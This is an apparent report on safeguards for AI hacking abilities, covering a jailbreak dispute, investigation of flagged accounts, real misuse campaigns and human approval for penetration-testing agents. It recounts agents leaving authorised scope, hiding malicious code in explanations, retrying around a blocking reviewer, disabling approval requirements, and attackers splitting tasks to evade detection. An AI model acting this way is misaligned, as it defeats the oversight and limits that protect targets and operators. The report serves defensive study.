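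Anthropic later tested whether weaker models could do what Fable had done in the Amazon report. It found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration exploit.

This is strong evidence that the answers Amazon obtained gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. It doesn't by itself rule out that the same method could have produced something worse, which was the officials' main worry. Anthropic says the method exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. Fox Business, citing administration officials, reported that it gave access to the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. Most outsiders couldn't judge which account was right because they hadn't seen Amazon's report.

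Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, had read it at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argues that the behavior was ordinary defensive work and that blocking it would make the model worse at fixing flaws. CyberScoop reports that dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Senator Mark Warner questioned whether the administration's hostility towards Anthropic had influenced the decision. Anthropic was already in a legal dispute with the Pentagon, but Sacks denied any connection.

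*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use. An official told Axios that any future model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration before release.

### The return of Fable 5 and the cost of the fix

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a retrained classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the method in Amazon's report in more than 99 percent of cases. According to Anthropic, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

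The 99 percent figure applies to one known method and doesn't measure how well the classifier stops new ones. Anthropic also conceded that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. it-daily describes cases in which Fable switched to Opus when asked to find unused lines of code. Programmers working in C, C++ and Rust seemed to have the most trouble, and ordinary programming terms such as "unsafe" or "hook" in a project could trigger a block or a switch.

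AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks* reports that Fable scored about 10 points lower on the Apex Sway test than in June. The score fell most in observability, which means tracking what running software does. The drop is consistent with more switches to Opus, but a single test can't show how much performance ordinary users lost. Moussouris complained that such "trigger-happy guardrails" stop defenders while foreign adversaries keep working.

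Anthropic has shown it can later reduce a safety margin. In August, a change to Fable's biology classifiers cut the number of switches for biology questions by about 85 percent in Anthropic's tests, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The margin seems harder to reduce for hacking. Anthropic now charges users for some blocked biology requests, explaining that its false positive rates are lowest in biology and two other fields, neither of which is cybersecurity.

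### A proposed scale for jailbreaks

The dispute over Fable 5 was partly about whether the jailbreak was serious, and the industry had no agreed way to decide. Anthropic has since drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0, for a finding with no real effect on security, to CJS-4, for a critical one, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the last. The rating combines scores for four things:

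- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available
- how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could learn the method

If the first score is zero, the rating is CJS-0 whatever the other scores are. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum rating, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak produced a new critical flaw in widely used software, even if the method rarely worked.

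Anthropic illustrates the first score with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in common logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would now rate CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw.

By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, much weaker models could do the same things, so the finding would probably rate CJS-0 too. Officials who believed the method unlocked all of Mythos's abilities would have scored it near the top. The scale wouldn't have settled that disagreement on June 12, but it would have shown both sides that the most important test was whether the method could make Fable do something other models couldn't.

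## Human investigation of flagged accounts

Most sessions that a classifier flags are harmless, so in serious cases developers have an analyst examine the account before deciding what to do about it.

### From a flag to a decision

Suppose a user with Red Team Access spends a week attacking a hospital's patient portal, and the classifier flags several of their requests. The developer would first rank the case by how much harm the work could do and how far it has progressed. A working exploit against a live system should be reviewed before a question about an old flaw. An analyst would then read the flagged conversations and search for related accounts.

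According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, its investigators also get leads from the company's enforcement team, partners who track attackers, and public sources. They try to identify who is behind the activity where the evidence allows, and they use what they learn to improve the classifiers.

Evidence from outside the conversations often connects accounts to a known group. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), a series of case studies, describes how investigators used posts in a Telegram channel to tie malware developers to Russian-speaking criminals. In a phishing case, OpenAI found a ChatGPT account registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. It matched a third group, which wrote in Korean, to a report by the security company Trellix, noting overlapping technical traces.

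Linking accounts matters most when each one does very little. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* describes a July 2026 attempt to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. More than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests, fewer than four each on average. The aim was to copy a model's abilities, but hackers can divide their work in the same way. OpenAI still isn't sure whether one group controlled all the accounts.

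The analyst's findings can lead to a warning, a narrower access tier or a ban. If a criminal has stolen an honest customer's key, the developer needs to cancel the key and tell the customer, since a ban alone would punish the victim. If the activity has reached other organizations' systems, the developer may also notify those organizations and the authorities.

An early ban stops the attack but warns the attacker, who may switch to accounts the analyst hasn't found yet. Waiting lets the analyst learn more, but the damage continues in the meantime.

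### What the analyst can and can't see

If records are stored, an analyst can read the requests, the answers and the output of any tools the agent used, and can also study the pattern of use. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic's investigators inferred that software was driving the model because requests came so fast, at times several per second. Far more text went in than came out, which indicated that the model was analyzing stolen data.

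None of this shows whether the hospital agreed to the test. A criminal's records may look like a professional's. One Russian-speaking group that Anthropic investigated in 2026 kept a scope file for each target, as a penetration tester would. The analyst could ask the account holder for the signed contract and check it with the hospital, but that takes time and may reveal the test to people who weren't supposed to know about it.

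Genuine permission for some of a user's work doesn't show that the rest is legitimate either. In another of Anthropic's cases, a criminal claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies the criminal had also broken into and extorted. An analyst who saw only the bounty reports would have had good reason to clear the account.

The analyst also sees only what a user does with one developer's models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that banned users increasingly seemed to combine several AI models. A request that looks harmless at OpenAI may be part of an attack that the user planned with another company's model.

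### How long the reading takes

The moderate classifier in the earlier example produced 20,880 flags from a million sessions. If an analyst spends ten minutes on each flag, reviewing them all takes 3,480 hours, or 435 eight-hour days, and only 150 of those hours are spent on malicious sessions.

Ranking the flags can reduce this workload. The second row of the table below assumes that the top-ranked tenth of flags contains 80 percent of the malicious sessions the classifier caught. All three rows assume that analysts never misjudge a session they read, which is optimistic given what they can't see.

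| What analysts read | Hours | Malicious sessions found | Malicious sessions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every flag from the moderate classifier | 3,480 | 900 | 100 |
| The highest-ranked tenth of those flags | 348 | 720 | 280 |
| Every flag from the strict classifier | 16,815 | 990 | 10 |

Ranking cuts review time by 90 percent but leaves unread 180 malicious sessions that the classifier had flagged. To check how good the ranking is, the developer could have analysts read a random 5 percent of the low-ranked flags. This would take about 157 hours and find about nine malicious sessions, enough for a rough estimate of how many remain among the unread flags.

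Not every low-ranked session will be minor. An attack split into innocuous-looking pieces may never produce a high-ranking flag, and neither may an intruder who uses a stolen account for ordinary work, as the Mythos Preview group reportedly did. Grouping flags by account before ranking them would help with the split attack, unless the attacker has also split it between accounts.

Developers also have to choose how to rank flagged accounts. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that high-risk users now differ from low-risk ones in orchestration rather than technical skill. Orchestration here means how far a user has the model run the many steps of an attack as one operation. Anthropic has adjusted its detection to reflect this, but legitimate testers also run teams of agents, so the signal will raise some false alarms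 among approved users.

### Why review needs stored records

Under zero data retention, an analyst has no stored conversations to review, and some attacks are visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of a user who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one gets through.

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began keeping prompts and answers from Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability for 30 days, including for business customers who had zero data retention on other models. By default, its staff can't read them. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation in limited circumstances, for example after an automated flag. Anthropic records each access in a log that the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires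 the company to keep it.

Many banks, hospitals and law firms found this hard to accept, because they have their own duties about who may see confidential material. Anthropic had warned that the policy could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow (Metz, *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*). OpenAI told customers in August that it would keep offering zero data retention for its frontier models.

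The conflict is clearest on Amazon's Bedrock service. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program normally requires data retention, but Bedrock didn't support human review, so in October Anthropic admitted only Bedrock customers that were already exempt from retention for Fable 5.1. Anthropic's analysts therefore couldn't read the records of the Bedrock customers it admitted. Anthropic was probably relying on its judgement of those organizations instead of reviewing their use.

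By early December, the program's rules for Bedrock required Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that Anthropic opened as a public beta on November 23. A hospital that can't get into the beta could use Claude Platform on AWS, a separate service that offers every tier, but there Anthropic handles the retained data itself.

With the new safeguards, the customer keeps the 30 days of records in its own cloud storage and holds the encryption keys. Software scans the records for patterns across sessions, including signs of stolen credentials. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) explains that a suspicious pattern produces a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team. The Safety Case contains no prompts or answers, but the team can look those up in its own storage. According to Metz, Anthropic also gets an alert but can't see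 the underlying data. On Bedrock, Amazon runs the whole system.

OpenAI is testing a similar arrangement called Private Safety Processing. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says OpenAI staff see only the category and severity of an alert, which they can use to decide on enforcement. Customers who want to appeal can choose to show OpenAI the conversations.

One advantage of leaving the review to customers is that they can find out at once whether anyone had approved the work, which the developer's analyst can't do. The hospital's security team could check this if, for example, an intruder used a stolen key to attack the hospital's own portal or an agent went beyond its instructions there. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that regulated companies already have staff with the training and clearance to read such material.

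Customer-controlled storage of conversations is a much weaker arrangement when the customer is the attacker. A front company would be reviewing its own misconduct, and the developer would have to decide whether to ban it based on little more than an alert. The developer's analysts also couldn't compare the customer's conversations with those of other suspects. This makes the original vetting of the customer more important.

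### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-documented investigation concerns the Chinese state-sponsored campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the campaign had roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries.

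The attackers' software divided the campaign into small technical tasks and gave them to separate copies of Claude, so each task looked legitimate by itself. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source penetration testing programs. An analyst who looked only at a single task or at the tools would have had little reason to suspect espionage.

The human operators did an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the work, mainly choosing targets and approving the move to a more serious stage:

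| Stage | What the AI did | What the operators approved |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking in | Found a flaw and prepared an exploit | Using the exploit against the target |
| Spreading through the network | Collected passwords and other credentials and worked out what they opened | Using the stolen credentials, especially on sensitive systems |
| Taking data | Extracted records and sorted them by intelligence value | Which data to take out and keep |

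In Anthropic's example of a break-in, the AI worked for one to four hours and the operators for two to ten minutes. In its example of a database theft, the AI worked for two to six hours and the operators for five to twenty minutes. The campaign thus had human approval steps, but the operators who gave approval wanted the attack to succeed.

After detecting the activity, Anthropic investigated for ten days. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organizations where appropriate and worked with the authorities, then published the case on November 13. Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so the time to detection is unknown. It says only that the attackers' cover story worked long enough for them to launch the campaign, and that their sustained activity eventually led to detection. Since a break-in could take a few hours, even a delay of several days would have mattered.

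### Other published cases

In August 2025, Anthropic described a North Korean scheme to get jobs by fraud, a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware, and an extortion operation that used the company's coding agent. People still directed the extortion closely. In October, OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, a count that also covers scams and propaganda. It found that attackers were using its models to speed up familiar methods, not gaining new offensive abilities. Anthropic's espionage case, disclosed a month later, suggested that speed alone could change what a small team can do.

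Outside researchers at the Israeli company Gambit Security uncovered the next major case. According to Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT* (2026), they found that an attacker had broken into at least nine Mexican public bodies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. Gambit put the theft at 195 million citizen records. Schneier, in *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, relays Gambit's finding that Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent but later complied and ran thousands of commands on government networks.

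Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts, which suggests that it learned of the campaign, or at least of its extent, from outside the company. OpenAI said it had identified the attacker's attempts to misuse its models and the models had refused. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that OpenAI also banned the accounts and thanked Gambit. The campaign lasted about seven weeks, so a 30-day record would have covered only part of it.

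Anthropic's newest hacking cases, published in September 2026, cover activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They include the stolen-key and AI-vendor attacks that exploited other customers' access. The largest operations show how much the users behind them differ:

| Users | Targets | What they achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | More than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole a drone vision company's development software |
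| Chinese-speaking espionage group | About 50 organizations | Broke into an education technology company and a retailer; one research project produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month |
| Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group | Several companies, including an airline and an energy company | Took more than a terabyte from one technology provider, and data on about 200 customers of another company |
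| One French-speaking political hacker | 42 political parties, media outlets and related organizations | Got inside at least 14 |

Two members of the Chinese-speaking group were undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a security company. On an application form, they might have looked like the students and junior researchers whom defenders want to recruit. Anthropic banned the accounts and added monitoring to catch related activity.

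OpenAI banned accounts in October 2026 over Russian and Iranian propaganda, not hacking. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed* notes that OpenAI didn't disclose how many accounts were involved.

### How much goes undetected

These cases show that investigation catches some serious attackers, but not what share of them, because the reports can't include attackers nobody noticed. A rise in bans could mean more misuse or better detection. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, points out that Anthropic's September report gives no broader figures even for the misuse the company detects.

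The 832 banned accounts don't fill this gap. Anthropic says they are only some of the accounts it banned during that year, chosen because it had enough detail to assess the attackers' techniques. Careful users and those with short-lived accounts are probably underrepresented, and users who escaped detection are absent.

The most direct way to look for missed cases is to read random sessions that no classifier has flagged, but this is very inefficient. In the earlier example, 100 of the 979,120 unflagged sessions are malicious, or about one in 9,800. Analysts would need about 1,670 hours to read 10,000 of these sessions and could expect about one to be malicious, which they might fail to recognize.

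A developer could instead hire testers to run simulated attacks on systems set up for the purpose, without telling the analysts. Because the developer would know how many attacks there were, it could measure what share the analysts caught and how long they took to catch each one. The test would cover only the methods the testers think of, and real attackers may use others.

Cases found by outsiders can also help estimate how many campaigns a developer misses. Suppose security companies and police, working from victims' computers, find 20 campaigns that used the developer's model, and the developer had already caught 12 of them. That would suggest the developer catches about 60 percent of campaigns, so if it has caught 60 in all, the true total would be around 100. This method assumes that the developer and the outsiders find cases independently. In practice, noisy attacks are easier for both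 to notice, so the real detection rate is probably lower.

To make that calculation, researchers would need to know who noticed each case first. Anthropic sometimes reports this. For example, it says a tip from a group investigating Russian influence led it to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. If developers reported this for every case, along with the dates of the first misuse and the first flag, outsiders could begin to estimate the share of cases missed and the typical delay before a flag.

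## Human approval before an AI agent runs an exploit

With an approval step, the agent's software holds a risky action until someone allows it, whereas an investigator usually reads an account's records after the agent has acted. In a penetration test, approval can prevent an exploit from damaging the system under test or hitting a system outside the scope. It gives no protection when the person approving is a criminal, as in the espionage campaign of 2025.

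### One test from start to finish

Suppose the hospital's tester hands the work on the patient portal to an agent. With approval before each exploit, the test could go like this:

1. The hospital's head of IT signs a document that lists the portal's addresses, the dates, the permitted kinds of attack and a person to phone if something breaks.
2. The tester enters those limits into the software that runs the agent.
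3. The agent scans the portal and notes which software versions it uses. This changes nothing on the server, so the software doesn't ask anyone first.
4. The agent suspects that a flaw in the login page exposes other patients' records. It writes an exploit and tries it on a private copy of the portal.
5. Before the exploit reaches the real portal, the software pauses the agent and sends the tester an approval request.
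6. The tester approves, refuses or asks for a change, such as waiting until night. If nobody answers, the exploit doesn't run.
7. The software checks the target's address again and runs exactly what the tester approved. If the agent rewrites the exploit, it needs a new approval.
8. The software logs the request, the decision, the command and the result.
9. The agent deletes the accounts and files it created, and the tester checks that they are gone.

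*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) describes a test on a real university network that used parts of this procedure. The researchers gave their agent twelve ranges of permitted addresses and a login to use only within them. They told it to exploit every flaw it could find there, but not to touch other addresses or expose university data. The form for reporting a flaw included a table of things to clean up, such as a test account to delete once the flaw was repaired.

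The log matters most if the hospital later complains that the agent went too far. A tester who keeps the log could also edit it. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (dos Santos, 2026) proposes making edits visible by giving each record a fingerprint computed from its contents and the previous record's fingerprint. If someone changes or deletes an old record, the later fingerprints no longer match. A person who controls the whole log could still recompute every fingerprint, so the software should regularly send the latest one to an outsider.

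### What the reviewer needs to see

A request that says only "Run exploit?" gives the tester nothing to judge. A useful request for the login page might contain the following:

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Target | The portal's login page, with its address and the exact command |
| Proof that it is in scope | The matching line in the signed document, valid until Friday |
| Expected effect | Opens one made-up patient's record without a password |
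| Risk of damage | May slow logins for about a minute; caused no crash on the private copy |
| How to undo it | End the session and delete the test account |

Some effects of an exploit can't be undone. If the exploit opened a real patient's record, deleting the test account wouldn't make the record private again, and if it crashed a server, a restart wouldn't recover the ten minutes a doctor lost during the outage. For such actions, the reviewer needs to know whether a safer demonstration would prove the same point.

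The reviewer also needs evidence that the flaw exists. In dos Santos's proposed framework, each claim needs a receipt, such as the server's actual response, and a check outside the model has to accept it. A second model's agreement doesn't count as evidence.

If the agent writes the whole approval request, the reviewer is relying on the agent's own account of what the exploit does. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reports that in simulations by AISI, GPT-6 Astra submitted code to open-source projects with explanations that sometimes concealed the malicious part. Those explanations went to the projects' simulated maintainers, not to a reviewer of the agent's own actions, but a misleading approval request would work the same way. The software can reduce this risk by taking the target from the command and looking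 up the scope on its own, though the expected effect is harder to fill in without the agent's help.

### How often the agent should ask

Asking more often gives a person more control but takes more time. In a hypothetical test, the agent runs 2,000 commands, of which 40 exploit a flaw or change data:

| What the reviewer approves | Reviewing time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Every command | About 17 hours, at 30 seconds each | The reviewer may stop reading carefully |
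| Risky classes of action | 3 hours 20 minutes, at 5 minutes each | The software may treat a risky command as harmless |
| A plan for the whole test | 1 hour | The agent may find something the plan didn't foresee |
| Only the final results | 2 hours | Any damage has already happened |

Requiring approval for every command suits a short test of a fragile system. For longer tests, approval by class of command is usually better, because the reviewer can spend five minutes on an exploit instead of 30 seconds on each of a thousand harmless scans. The extra time doesn't guarantee a careful review.

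Approval by class depends on how the software classifies actions. The same command may be safe on a web server and dangerous on a machine that controls an infusion pump. NeuroSploit, an open-source testing tool that dos Santos develops, handles industrial equipment by adding up scores for the action, the asset, the protocol, the privileges involved and how far damage could spread. It forbids commands that disrupt the equipment but allows the agent to read from it.

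A plan can settle recurring questions, such as whether the agent may guess passwords. It works poorly as the only approval, since the agent writes most exploits in response to what it finds. Reviewing the final results can catch a false finding before the hospital spends money on it, but it can't prevent a crash. The tester could therefore agree on a plan with the hospital, approve each exploit before it runs against the live portal, and read the report before sending it.

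OpenAI recommends something close to this combination for its code-scanning add-on. *Codex Security plugin* tells users to keep the first scan read-only, review commands that run software or reproduce a flaw before approving them, and review every patch before merging it. The security vendor Penligent also lists approval rules, evidence requirements and clean-up among the controls a testing assistant needs, though a vendor's blog is weak evidence of what its customers do.

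Some research agents have no approval step. *APT-Agent* (2026) describes a system that, once a person names the target, goes from scanning the machine to controlling it without further human intervention. It operates Metasploit, a widely used collection of exploits, and when an exploit gives it basic access to a machine, it tries to upgrade that access by itself. This saves a tester work on a practice network, but on the hospital's network, nobody would have a chance to object before the agent exploited a flaw it had found.

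### Who should approve

The tester is a natural choice to approve an exploit because they are available during the test and can read the code. But they also want findings for the report, and may underestimate the harm to the hospital being tested because they don't run it. Nor can they consent on the hospital's behalf to anything outside the signed scope.

The hospital can give that consent, and its staff know which server also handles prescriptions. But they may not understand the exploit, and they may take hours to answer. Asking the security staff would also spoil a test of whether they notice an attack, so the hospital would have to choose a reviewer who keeps the test secret from them.

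The AI developer is independent of both, so it is the only one of the three that could refuse a dishonest tester. But it knows little about the hospital's systems and can't easily tell whether the signed document is genuine. It would also need reviewers on duty at all hours for every customer. A developer is better placed to stop clearly dangerous behavior than to decide whether an exploit is safe to run on a particular server.

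These strengths are a reason to divide the job. The hospital would set the limits and approve anything that could interrupt care, the tester would approve ordinary exploits within those limits, and the developer would watch for signs that the agent had ignored the other two.

The hospital's limits protect it better if the tester can't rewrite them. NeuroSploit reads the scope from a digitally signed grant, but it currently uses the same secret key to sign and check grants. A tester who holds that key to check the hospital's grant could therefore also forge one. Dos Santos recommends a pair of keys instead, with the hospital keeping the one that signs and the testing software holding one that can only check.

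### Approval enforced by software and approval that depends on the model

There are two ways to make an agent stop for approval. The software around the model can hold every action of a certain kind until a reviewer answers, regardless of how the model behaves. Or the tester can write "ask before you exploit anything" in the model's instructions and rely on the model to follow the instruction.

Researchers often use written instructions to limit what agents do. *ATOBench* (2026), which tests how well agents confirm flaws when the target gives misleading evidence, uses them to set the agents' scope and ban destructive actions. The instructions also bar agents from asking the user for clarification during the test. This makes sense when nobody is there to answer, but it means any approval has to come before the run starts.

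*ScopeBench* (2026) measures how well agents stay within scope in 30 scenarios where they can reach their goal only by leaving it. An AI judge checked the complete record of each run for actions outside the scope. Depending on the model, agents left the scope in an estimated 13 to 66 percent of runs. The rate should be lower in most real tests, which offer some way to make progress within the scope. But an agent testing a hospital with a well-protected portal would be in much the same position as the agents in these scenarios.

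Software can enforce a test's scope without relying on the model's judgement. Under dos Santos's framework, the software allows an action only if the grant's signature is genuine, its dates are valid, nobody is reusing an old grant, and the target and action fall within both the grant and the tester's own settings. The agent can narrow these limits during the test but never widen them. These checks prevent out-of-scope attacks but don't require a person to approve an exploit within the scope, so they complement an approval step.

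Such enforcement seems rare in published tools. Dos Santos found no sign of it in the material analyzed for four other systems, PentestGPT, Cochise, MAPTA and PentestJudge, though some may have it in code the comparison didn't cover. NeuroSploit itself received only partial credit. It rejected forged and expired grants, and it removed an outside machine from the agent's list of targets. But when the main target lay outside the grant, NeuroSploit started gathering information about it anyway. This failure shows that a signed grant limits an agent only if the tool checks it properly. The tool's developer reported the failure, which makes it more believable than a perfect score would have been.

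An agent often finds systems that the written scope doesn't clearly cover. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) proposes that a separate model estimate the probability that each newly found system is in scope and send doubtful cases to a person. For example, if the scope excludes a site called "staging", a site called "internal-staging" might score 0.55. The same system and scope always get the same score, though that score can be wrong. *ScopeJudge* (2026) studies a similar monitor that checks each action before the agent takes it, and examines how much context the monitor needs to match human experts.

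OpenAI's Codex requires approval for certain commands that would run outside a restricted area. A second model, called Auto-review, blocks the commands it considers unsafe and tells the agent not to try anything similar. In OpenAI's tests of how agents react to such a refusal, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around it in 5 percent of runs, mostly by retrying nearly the same command, while GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around it. In 0.3 percent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited gaps in a badly configured Auto-review. Approval enforced by software therefore depends on a setup the agent can't bypass.

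The agent must also be unable to change the approval settings. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its employees' past coding tasks with Astra in a simulation, and its monitor flagged 34 of them, or 0.06 percent, for serious misbehavior. In one, a user wanted a helper that would run every hour and fix failing code checks. Without asking, Astra gave the helper every available permission and turned off the approval requirement for the helper's individual actions. Such flags were rare, but a penetration test gives an agent much more dangerous permissions than an ordinary coding task does.

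Written instructions still help. OpenAI gives its agents a confirmation policy, which lists actions that need the user's approval, such as making purchases. In difficult simulated office tasks, the policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorized transactions from 38.0 to 7.4 percent. It helped Astra less, because Astra rarely caused harm without it. Astra's overall rate of harmful outcomes fell from 3.4 to 3.0 percent.

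### Whether Astra asks before leaving the scope

AISI's test of Astra shows what can happen when approval depends on the model asking. Astra had to solve a hard hacking challenge. The public internet wasn't on the list of networks in scope, but access to it seemed to have been left on by accident. Most runs began with a summary of earlier attempts, all of which had failed. Other AI models simulated every tool, website and person, so no attack reached a real system. AISI switched off the classifiers that would normally block much of this behavior.

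Souly and colleagues wrote 100 scenarios and ran each five times. They then looked more closely at the ten that had most often led Astra out of scope in early tests. They counted a run as an attack if Astra created a fake identity, tried to influence the maintainers of an outside project, or tried to deliver malicious code to them. Whenever Astra asked the user a question, it got the same automatic reply: "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement".

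OpenAI's system card for Astra and AISI's later, fuller report give different figures:

| | System card | AISI's report, ten most provoking scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Considered the scope in its reasoning | 100% of runs in a subset likely to provoke attacks | Frequently |
| Asked for permission | 81% | 82% |
| Went ahead after only automatic replies | 27% | Treated the reply as permission in 44% |
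| Left the scope under the ordinary instructions | 60 of 499 runs | 26 of 50 runs |
| Left the scope when the instructions ruled it out more clearly | 2 of 500 runs | 4 of 49 runs |

The last two rows differ mainly because the system card covers a much wider set of scenarios. AISI also made the simulation more realistic after its early tests, which may explain some of the remaining differences. AISI reports that Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 29 percent of its runs overall, compared with 6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5.

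Astra sometimes attacked targets it had already concluded were out of scope, reasoning that the attack was harmless, that nobody had explicitly forbidden it or that no other route was left. In some runs it recognized that the reply was automatic and went ahead anyway.

The high rate of asking is encouraging because it gave the software a chance to stop the attack in most runs. However, the software answered every question with an instruction to proceed. This is the default in AISI's software and a standard choice for testing agents that work alone. A tester who leaves an agent running overnight should change that setting so that the action stays on hold while the question is unanswered. That wouldn't be enough by itself, because Astra also frequently attacked without asking, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked.

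The clearer instructions added one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. On the ten most provoking scenarios, this sentence reduced the rate of attacks from 52 to 8 percent. Every tester should include it, but 8 percent is far too high for a live hospital network without other controls.

Astra may also have behaved worse because it suspected it was in a simulation. It often considered that possibility and sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulated tools. AISI thinks this may explain some of the attacks but still finds the behavior concerning. An agent could also mistake a real system for a simulation.

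### OpenAI's monitor for unauthorized actions

The monitor that OpenAI runs on Astra looks for signs that the agent has gone beyond what the user wanted, such as an unauthorized transfer of sensitive data or destructive changes that nobody requested. What happens after a serious warning depends on how the customer uses the model:

| Where the agent runs | What happens |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT or Codex | The task pauses, and the user may be able to review it and let it continue |
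| ChatGPT on a phone, or any request with zero data retention | The task may end without a detailed explanation or a way to resume |
| Responses API, with the conversation linked across requests | The task stops, and nobody can resume it |
| Responses API, without that link | The customer can receive an alert, but the task isn't stopped automatically |
| Chat Completions API, an older interface | This monitor doesn't apply |

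The monitor doesn't stop a task whose requests aren't linked, because it can't identify which requests belong together. It doesn't cover Chat Completions, because Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time there.

OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* tells users whose task has been paused to open the findings and compare them with the agent's recent actions and the original instructions. If they can't tell whether it is safe to continue, the task should stay stopped. If they let the task continue, the monitor keeps running and may pause it again.

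The monitor doesn't hold up each action, so an exploit could crash the patient portal before the pause. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns that stopping the task doesn't undo earlier actions, and tells API customers to keep human approval for consequential actions in addition to monitoring.

A complete stop in the API prevents a careless or malicious user from clicking "continue". In a legitimate test, however, the stopped agent may leave behind a test account or an open connection to the hospital's server. Someone then has to find and remove these by hand, which is easier if the testing software has logged each change. OpenAI tells customers not to retry the task automatically, but to save the records and have the person responsible review what the agent did.

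The alerts contain less information than a good approval request. The first message has only an identification number, which the customer's software must use to look up the details. The stated reason is at most a general category, and it may be missing for customers with zero data retention. A record that the system paused the request doesn't mean the agent stopped. The hospital's tester would need the agent's log to find out which server was involved.

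A warning can also be a false alarm. OpenAI expects some on long-running agent tasks. Penetration tests often run long and involve access to sensitive data, so they are likely to set off more false alarms than most work.

### What the access programs require

Anthropic and OpenAI mostly require permission for a test as a whole. Anthropic's rules require a person to authorize a red team's test before it starts and to review the results of a managed service's work afterward. They don't require anyone to approve individual exploits, even for Specialized Access.

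OpenAI doesn't list human approval of each exploit as a condition for using Daybreak Blue, Daybreak Red or GPT-6 Cyber. It says that people review consequential changes and that wider access comes with "scope controls", but this is a general description of the product. The advice to review commands in the code-scanning add-on isn't a condition of access either.

The tester and the hospital know the systems better than the developer does, which is one reason to leave these decisions to them. But one authorized test can include dozens of exploits, and an agent can run them faster than a human tester would. A developer could require approved customers to use software that holds each exploit against a live system until a named person approves it. The developer would not have to review the exploits itself, but for the strongest tiers it could ask to see the log of approvals and refusals.

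## How well people and automated reviewers judge approval requests

Requiring human approval before each exploit protects the hospital's patient portal only if the reviewer notices the exploits that shouldn't run. Users of coding agents approve nearly every request, and in experiments people have missed many dangerous ones. Developers have therefore started letting a second AI model answer most requests.

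### What users approve in practice

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 percent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 percent.

Users can have a high approval rate even if they review requests carefully. If only 3 in 100 requests are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 97 percent. But users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they read plans more closely than single commands. Plans also give people more to disagree with, so closer reading may not explain all of the difference in rejection rates.

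Many users avoid some or all approval requests. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions start with approval switched off. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without a request. Some of these rules allow every command, and many more allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive.

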